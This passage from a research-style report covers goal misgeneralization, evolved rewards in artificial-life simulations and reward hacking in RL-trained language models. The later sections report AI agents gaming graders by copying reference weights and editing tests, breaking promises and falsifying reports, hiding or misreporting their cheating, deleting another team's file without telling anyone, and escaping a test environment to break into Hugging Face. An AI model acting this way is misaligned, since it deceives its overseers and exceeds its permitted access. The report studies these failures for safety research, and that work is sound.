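These changes take almost no computing time, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Designers of a more complicated system would have to guess which of the many things that stayed fixed in training might change later. The share of levels that must be varied also depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three new versions of Langosco's maze environments. With ordinary training, about 10 per cent of levels had to separate the goals in two of the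 versions, and about 1 per cent in the third.

Rare levels may fail to correct an agent because ordinary RL maximises the average score. Suppose one maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training can stop within 0.001 of the best possible average, it could produce this mouse.

Abdel Sadek's team therefore trained on regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

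regret(π, θ) = best possible score in θ − score of π in θ

A program called the adversary looks for training levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those levels. This is called minimax regret because the aim is to minimise the maximum regret. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would select the one maze in 1,000 where the cheese is elsewhere, because the mouse's regret there is close to 1.

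They proved that this works if training succeeds. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum scores at most ε below the best possible in any level, and therefore on average across any mixture of those levels it later meets. An adversary that only looked for low scores would not give this guarantee, because it could choose impossible mazes. PAIRED avoids such mazes by using the difference between two agents' scores, which is an estimate of regret.

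In practice the adversary has to find the relevant levels and estimate the regret in each. Abdel Sadek's team tested two methods. The simpler one stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it stores. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best score for each level, it prevented most of the failure in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Ordinary training needed such levels to make up 1 to 10 per cent of the total.

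But the true best score is usually unknown, so a practical substitute is the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. The agent rarely achieved a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so its regret there looked smaller than it was, and the adversary selected too few of the levels that would have corrected the agent.

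Training with regret took roughly twice as long (80 minutes instead of 40 in the two simpler environments) because the adversary needs extra games to evaluate levels. The method's assumptions are probably a greater limitation than the extra time. Someone must be able to create situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and the reward must be correct in those situations. If every available level has the cheese in the corner, the adversary can't choose a useful one unless it can move the cheese itself. And if the reward is wrong in some rare situation, the adversary could concentrate the training on that error.

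Other methods use outside information about the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of routes taken by a maze agent. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used the reward model for the last third of the agent's training. The agent generalised better in seven of the ten versions they tested, but not in the one where the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The judgements covered mazes with cheese in other places, but the agent continued training in the original mazes, where going to the corner still meant going to the cheese.

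Armstrong's team used a proprietary method that looks for different reward functions consistent with the training data. They applied it to unlabelled images from 50 of the new CoinRun levels and produced two candidates, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent before. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42 per cent. The method needed very little human input, but it required access to the new levels before the final test.

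A designer might also detect the wrong goal by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, a series of if-then rules, for a small grid in which the goal and the lava never moved. The rules solved that layout, but reading them showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. Such inspection is practical only when the rules are few enough to read. The maze network that Mini's team studied had 3.5 million parameters, and the team found only some of the parts that tracked the cheese.

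## Evolved goals that differ from fitness: artificial organisms and the comparison with human evolution

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal through a single training process, whereas animals acquire their goals through two. Natural selection shapes a brain that can learn, and the animal then learns during its own life. Selection depends on how many descendants the animal leaves, but its brain never receives that number and learns instead from the pleasure and pain that its genes attach to certain experiences. For example, a rat that likes sweet things learns where the fruit is without knowing that sugar helps it raise young.

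An animal's goals can therefore differ from fitness even if its learning works perfectly. In a simulation, researchers can define fitness, examine the inherited goals, and compare the two.

### Creatures born with a sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992) presented an early simulation of this kind in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how it worked. Agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. The simulation had no fitness function. An agent that gathered enough energy could reproduce, and one that starved or met a predator died.

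Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network used what the agent could see and the agent's own condition to compute a number for how good the situation was. Its weights never changed during the agent's life, so it acted as a set of inborn goals, such as "being near food is good". The action network chose which neighbouring square to move to. The agent inherited this network's starting weights, and learning then changed them. Offspring received a mutated copy of the original genome, so they did not inherit what their parent had learned.

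An agent learned by comparing its current evaluation with the one from the step before. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and published the code. For one of their types of agent, the learning rule is

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

Δθ = α · sign(r) · ∇ log π(a | x)

where E is the evaluation and x is what the agent observes. This is the RL update from the start of the report, with the sign of r in place of G − b. If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to take that step again. If a mutation makes the evaluation rise near predators, the same rule teaches the agent to approach predators.

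Ackley and Littman compared populations that evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that did both survived longest, those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping any trial in which the population was still alive after 2,000 steps.

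| Population | Average survival in steps | Still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The order of the three main groups matches the original. Surprisingly, evolution without learning did worse than random movement, though 2,000 steps may be too few for evolution to achieve much. The figures are also weak evidence that the evolved goals were good. Agents that only learned had no inherited goals, so their evaluation networks were presumably random, yet their populations survived for only about 6 per cent less time.

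Selection does not quite favour the survival of the population, either. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* recounts how Ackley edited the genes of some of his evolved creatures by hand, so that they could use resources the others had missed. The edited individuals did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller and closer to extinction.

### How a bad evaluation can persist

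Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations, the genes for valuing food hardly varied across the population, while the food-related genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation was that the early agents had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they valued it. Their descendants approached food from birth, so valuing it mattered less. Biologists call this gradual replacement of learned behaviour by inborn behaviour the Baldwin effect.

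Once good behaviour is inborn, selection has little power to remove a bad goal. Suppose a mutation that damages the evaluation network appears in a fraction u of offspring, and agents that carry it leave a fraction s fewer offspring than the rest. If agents reproduce by copying themselves and the damage never reverses, the share of the population with the bad goal settles at

q = u / s

With u = 0.001, a goal that halves the number of offspring stays at 0.2 per cent of the population. If inborn behaviour offsets most of the harm, so that the goal reduces the number of offspring by only 0.5 per cent, its share rises to 20 per cent. If the reduction is smaller than u, the goal spreads to the whole population. Ackley and Littman used the term "shielding" for one of the effects in their runs, and it also fits here because good inherited behaviour protects a bad goal from selection.

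Learning can also protect poorly adapted agents from selection. It did so in a simulated population studied by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), perhaps because the agents could learn to compensate for what they had inherited.

A goal's effect on fitness can also change with an agent's age. In the rebuilt simulation, an agent that climbs a tree becomes invisible to predators. If its evaluation network rates being in a tree highly, each climb raises the evaluation and each descent lowers it, so the agent learns to climb more readily and come down less often. This could save the agent's life when it is young but starve it when it is old. If it has already reproduced several times by then, selection against the goal is weak.

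The reversal in the food genes is only indirect evidence that any of this happened, because a gene that varies more isn't necessarily harmful. It does show that selection on the inherited goals had weakened, which is the condition under which harmful ones can accumulate.

### The best reward for a limited learner

An inaccurate goal can also help. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made the task fairly easy, because their evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy's agents had to work out from less obvious signals which situations were good for fitness. The evaluations that evolved were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved the agents' behaviour.

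Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a general problem. Take an agent A with a fixed learning algorithm, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life h. Give the agent an internal reward function r, let it live and learn in many of these environments, and record its average fitness. The optimal reward is the one for which that average is highest:

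r* = argmax E[ F(h) | A learns from r ]

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the candidate rewards include fitness itself. An agent that could always work out the behaviour with the highest expected fitness would gain nothing from a different reward. But real learners have limited time and explore partly at random, and a different reward can make up for some of these limits.

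The 2009 paper tests this with an agent on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one life to the next. Every step on which the agent is not hungry adds one point of fitness, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Water adds no fitness. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent learns by Q-learning over a life of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was

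| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would have the same value in both columns. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst while the agent was hungry, and the best penalty was 0.04 per step.

The penalty helps because it makes drinking improve the reward at once. Without it, drinking leads to a reward only after a long delay. Suppose the food is ten steps from the water. An agent that walks straight there has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of arriving before it gets thirsty, but one that wanders for 50 steps has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. An untrained agent therefore rarely gets a meal after a drink. Even when it does, this form of Q-learning passes the value of the meal back only one step at a time, so the agent must make the trip repeatedly before it learns to value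 drinking.

If the thirst penalty is too large, the agent eats too little. At a distance of ten steps, each drink leads to about 3.5 meals on average, and the agent then walks back thirsty for about 6.5 steps. By the table, each meal is worth 0.51 more than being hungry and not thirsty, so a trip gains about 1.8 and loses 6.5 × 0.04 ≈ 0.26 to thirst. If the penalty were 0.3, the trip would lose about 1.95, and the agent would get more reward by staying at the water and drinking all day. Singh and colleagues also found that some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but the agent ate too little. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the thirst penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because the penalty is not a difference of potentials.

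A second experiment produced something like play. The food was inside two boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, although this added nothing to their fitness, and were ready to collect the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn about boxes only when the food appeared.

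An evolved reward is well tested only in situations that occur often. In the hungry-thirsty world, the agent is seldom thirsty but not hungry, because this happens only when thirst returns just as it eats, at about one meal in ten. If the search had assigned this combination a reward of −1 instead of 1, a meal would still have given an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so the agent would probably have behaved in much the same way.

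But the two agents would behave differently in a world where thirst no longer prevented eating. The original agent could stay at the food and gain a point of fitness at every step. The altered one would not eat while thirsty and would keep walking to the water, gaining about 0.2 points per step. This is a thought experiment, not one of Singh's results, but it shows that a search over rewards can leave the same ambiguity as the CoinRun levels did.

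A reward for drinking treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people do the same when they specify rewards for machines, mixing what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it.

### The argument from human evolution

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for the general problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A base optimiser, such as natural selection or a training algorithm, searches for systems that score well. It may find a mesa-optimiser, a system that is itself an optimiser and has its own objective. The two objectives need not match. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training will often favour a proxy that is easier to compute than the real objective. For instance, a brain can register pain at once, but it is very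 hard to work out how an injury will affect the number of one's descendants.

Human beings are the main natural example of evolved goals that differ from fitness. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure of success inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who want food, sex, friendship, status and the happiness of their own children, and for most of human history pursuing those things tended to spread a person's genes. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and very few people regard this as a mistake. A man trying to maximise his genetic fitness would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed.

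Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison with human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to argue that AI companies will not get the goals they train for. In their view, even long training on one consistent criterion produces a mind with many other preferences, and the best way to satisfy those preferences may look nothing like the mind's behaviour in training.

The simulations support the first part of this argument. Singh's search compared rewards only by fitness, and it still selected one that made the agent value water. We know everything that went into the search, so no hidden selection pressure can explain the result. Ackley and Littman's runs add some evidence that selection can stop maintaining inherited goals. But neither experiment moved its agents to a world where pursuing the evolved goals no longer increased fitness. The CoinRun experiments did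 make a similar change, but their agents had learned their goal from reward. None of these agents could understand the process that had selected it. People can understand that process and still use contraception, so on this point the human example is better evidence than the simulations.

### Genes do not train a brain directly

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argues that the comparison pairs the wrong processes. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the network's connections directly, which natural selection cannot do to a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can at most specify the brain's general layout, its learning rules and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then form through learning, which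 Pope regards as the proper counterpart of AI training.

He uses ice cream to show why this matters. People today learn to like it by tasting it and finding it rewarding, not by misapplying what they learned about eating in the ancestral environment. On this reading, the human case is one of misspecification. The genes supplied a reward for sugar and fat that no longer tracks fitness, and the brain learned from that reward as one would expect. The human case is therefore more like the boat that circled for points than the agent that ran past the coin.

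Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer learning algorithm edits an inner algorithm that plays the game. When the brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm, and the inner one was a brain that could itself learn. Byrnes expects people to design a learning algorithm that powerful themselves, rather than use an automated search to find one.

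Pope is right about the structure, and the simulations share it. Ackley and Littman's genomes encoded goals and starting weights, and learning then adjusted the weights. If the engineer who writes a reward function corresponds to evolution, the human case is good evidence that a reward chosen for its results in one environment can give bad results in another. It is much weaker evidence about what a network will learn from a given reward.

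Defenders can make the sound but limited reply that the argument never depended on the mechanism, since the CoinRun agents learned a wrong goal through gradient descent.

 

Gradient descent gets far more information from each example than selection gets from each death, so it should correct a wrong goal much faster when that goal lowers reward in training. The extra information does not help correct wrong goals that do not lower reward in training.

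### A learner need not want its reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that an agent trained with reward will come to want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would rather receive the reward than eat the pizza. Turner argues that RL does not generally produce such agents, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it.

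In the policy update, the reward G scales the change to the network, but the network need not receive G as an input or predict it. Ackley and Littman's action networks learned in a similar way. When a step towards food raised the evaluation, that step became more likely, so the agent acquired a tendency to approach food, but this did not make it want high evaluations. If it could have rewired its evaluation network to always give the maximum, it would have had no reason to unless it had already done so by chance and learned from the result.

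Turner's thesis counts against the prediction that trained agents will want reward, but it does not imply that they will want what their designers intended. The CoinRun agent sought neither reward nor the coin. His thesis agrees with the argument from evolution in that respect, since people were selected for fitness but do not pursue it.

The essay is also limited in scope, and in September 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict how the world will respond. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records Gwern Branwen's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward of different plans and carries out the best one is aiming at reward in the ordinary sense. Singh's Q-learning agents partly fit this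 description, because they usually choose the action with the highest estimated future reward. Whether reward is the target therefore depends on the algorithm, and researchers have begun to measure this in language models.

### Eight billion people

Another objection is that human goals cannot have departed very far from fitness, because humans have reproduced so successfully. There are more than 8 billion of them, far more than before farming or modern medicine. Some go further and suggest that small families are an evolved response to certain conditions, including wealth, in which case they are not evidence that human goals differ from fitness.

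The size of the human population shows that a mismatch need not be a disaster. Most people still want children and look after them, and the proxies that selection produced served reproduction well for a long time. But the population grew largely because fewer children died, so its size does not show that people are trying to maximise reproduction. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, and that more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to replace each generation. Many people in those countries could afford to raise more children.

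If a population had 1.5 children per woman indefinitely, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the last, and after ten generations the population would be about 3 per cent of its original size. Such a steady decline is unlikely, because people who want large families leave more descendants, who may inherit or learn the same preference.

Culture could delay that correction. *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution* (2014) describes simulated agents that could learn from each other as well as from experience. Social learning supported a second evolutionary system, decoupled from the genetic one, and selection for the ability to learn could suppress selection for reproduction. A preference for small families could likewise spread from person to person faster than genes for large families pass from parent to child.

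## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

None of the evolved creatures or game-playing agents described so far could represent the process that scored them. A language model can, because it has learned from text about software tests, RL and earlier cases of cheating. It may also find the scoring code on the computer where it works.

### Rewarding code that passes its tests

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use RL to improve it at tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the marking program a grader. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, the grader scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the learning algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above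 average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program. One attempt fixes the fault and passes. Another writes the expected answers directly into the program and also passes, and the other six fail. The average reward is 0.25, so both passing attempts have G − b = 0.75 in the update rule, and training strengthens them equally. If the fault is too hard for the model to fix, only the fake repair passes. The average then falls to 0.125, and G − b for the fake repair rises to 0.875. A model is therefore especially likely to learn to cheat on tasks that are slightly too hard for it.

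Unlike evolutionary search over programs, RL changes the language model itself, so behaviour learned on one task can carry over to others. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions.

Tests can also be a poor proxy when the model doesn't cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code for real software tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

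### Models that knew the shortcut was unwanted

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were cheating in its evaluations. One task was to speed up a script that trained another model, while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. The evaluator timed the script and compared the resulting weights with a reference copy, so a model could copy the reference weights and skip the training. METR found cheating in almost every run of this task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a later attempt to repeat the finding. The loophole resembles the one in Sakana AI's evaluator, where the correct answer was already in memory.

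METR detected many of the cases by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It concluded that the models were aware that users did not want the cheating and cheated anyway. If that is right, the models differed from Sims's falling towers, which had no information about what he wanted.

This conclusion depends on how far one can trust written reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action, and that a model can act on a belief without writing it down. But these problems mostly make written reasoning a poor way to rule out cheating. If a model writes that the user would object to a shortcut and then takes it, a lack of information about the user's wishes can hardly be the explanation.

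Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. The rate of cheating ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied with how developers had trained each model after the text-prediction stage. When models cheated, they gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cases, and Thaman suggests that they often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

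Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small test of five models that included a version of METR's task, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes mention such an instruction in their reasoning and still ignore it.

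### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, presents evidence that learning to fake test results can make a model misbehave well beyond programming. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, rewarding models for overt cheating made them misbehave more often on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in these other ways.

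*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the result with a simple, public RL environment. The researchers averaged the final models from four or five training runs in each condition and ran them on a set of misalignment tests, including one of whether a model would disrupt a monitor. Models that had learned to cheat did worse on the tests overall.

Closing the loopholes in the training environment, so that cheating no longer earned reward, reduced the effect. Telling the model during training that the shortcut was permitted, which researchers call inoculation prompting, also reduced it.

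Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to cheat during training, probably improves its behaviour because RL strengthens whatever led to the reward. If a model is rewarded for cheating against the user's wishes, training strengthens a tendency to act against those wishes, but if the user has allowed the shortcut, the same action is just doing what the prompt permits. The method only limits what else the model learns from using an exploit; it doesn't improve the grader, and the model may still learn the exploit.

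The remedy may also leave some of the misalignment in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when a prompt contains certain contextual triggers. A developer who tested the model with ordinary questions could miss it.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether training the model beforehand on invented documents could provide the benefit of inoculation without a prompt. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. The documents did influence what the model learned from RL when they taught it a new association rather than overriding one it already had.

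### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

Emergent misalignment raises the possibility that RL teaches a model something more general than a set of exploits. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. "Grader" includes reward models, evaluations and monitors. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit is cheating but need not be reward-seeking. This definition is consistent with Turner's point that an agent can be trained with reward without pursuing it.

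The simplest way to test whether a model follows its grader's preference is to state that preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise the test. In one case, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a sign of an evaluation and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Højmark's team therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the grader rewards a particular behaviour. None of the documents showed an AI model behaving that way, so the model could not copy an example.

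The researchers' first attempts gave ambiguous results. A model that starts using double quotation marks after learning that the grader rewards them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers resolved this by giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies should follow the grader's preference if the model seeks reward, and the users' preference if it serves users.

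The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws on coding style. The researchers used three harmless choices of style, so that neither option was better code. If p₁ is the share of programs with a certain feature when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is the share when the other authority does, the measure is

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

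A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms make it fair to compare common and rare features, because a feature that already appears in 98 per cent of programs can rise by only 2 percentage points.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gap showed whom each model had been trained to please. It usually did, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

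### How reward-seeking grew during training

OpenAI then supplied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the RL run that gave o3 its capabilities. None had received safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the model had simply become more responsive to any documented preference, both kinds of gap should have grown. The gap in favour of the grader grew clearly in two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed in the other two.

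The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
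|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, but it had done so at about the same rate before it saw any documents, so this knowledge did not make an honest model dishonest. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though in those documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed.

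In a separate experiment, Højmark's team tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The team measured how far each model's coding style followed the grader's preference. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average difference between the paired copies was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that one exploit. The much smaller effect on Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, although documents about OpenAI's leadership may also have less influence on a model from another company.

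### Why more training may not remove it

As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. Langosco's team largely corrected the CoinRun agents by moving the coin in a few training levels, where running right no longer led to the reward.

No such level exists for reward-seeking. Suppose the developers find a case where the model does what the grader rewards instead of what they intended, and they correct the grader to reward honesty there. A reward-seeking model that learns of the change will be honest in that case and earn full reward. If the grader is still wrong elsewhere, the reward-seeking model will earn more than a model that follows its developers' intentions. A reward-seeking model with accurate beliefs about its grader can therefore never earn less than one that follows those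 intentions. If its beliefs are wrong, it may lose reward, but further training can correct those beliefs.

This argument shows that reward alone cannot single out the obedient model, but not that training must produce a reward-seeker. A model may start RL with a strong tendency to follow instructions, and nothing removes that tendency on tasks the grader scores correctly. The o3 result matters because it suggests that reward-seeking grew in a real training run.

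Reward-seeking also weakens the evidence from safety tests. The late o3 checkpoint would have looked fairly trustworthy in the promise test when given documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Its behaviour would be much harder to predict where there is no grader or the grader can be fooled. Højmark and colleagues add that some models might seek reward only as a means, for example to avoid modification. Their measure does not distinguish these models from those that seek approval for its own sake.

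The evidence for growth comes from one training run of one family of models, and OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Most of the tasks were short. In more complicated tasks, the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them, so a small gap could mean either little reward-seeking or a forgotten belief. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, so a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

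Training on the documents may change a model in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* found that its own documents made models more misaligned before any RL, mainly on the test of disrupting a monitor. This matters less when comparing o3 checkpoints, because all of them received the same treatment. A later checkpoint might still have absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because it reasoned for longer. Højmark's team examined these explanations and found that none accounted for the rise.

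### Cheating rates in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, cheating was still common among leading models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol detected a higher rate of cheating than METR had found in any other public model tested with its standard agent software. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) had found that every frontier model tested engaged in exploitation across a set of eight coding and non-coding settings, with Grok 4 the worst and Claude models the best.

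*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article of 6 December, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. The tracker covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

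| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The report also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

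*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's test covers agents that tamper with a score, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

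An average over 25 scenarios does not show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 4 per cent, almost the same as the two Claude models, if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one of every 25 runs in every scenario. The first model would have a specific fault that its developer could look for, while the second would be unreliable on any task.

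Results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they do not estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

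Cheating can also be hard to detect. When the grader in that benchmark marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected false alarms, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which materially changed what its solution did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgements by planting shortcuts in the tasks whose use a program can detect.

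Agents may also behave worse in teams than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Under instructions that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did.

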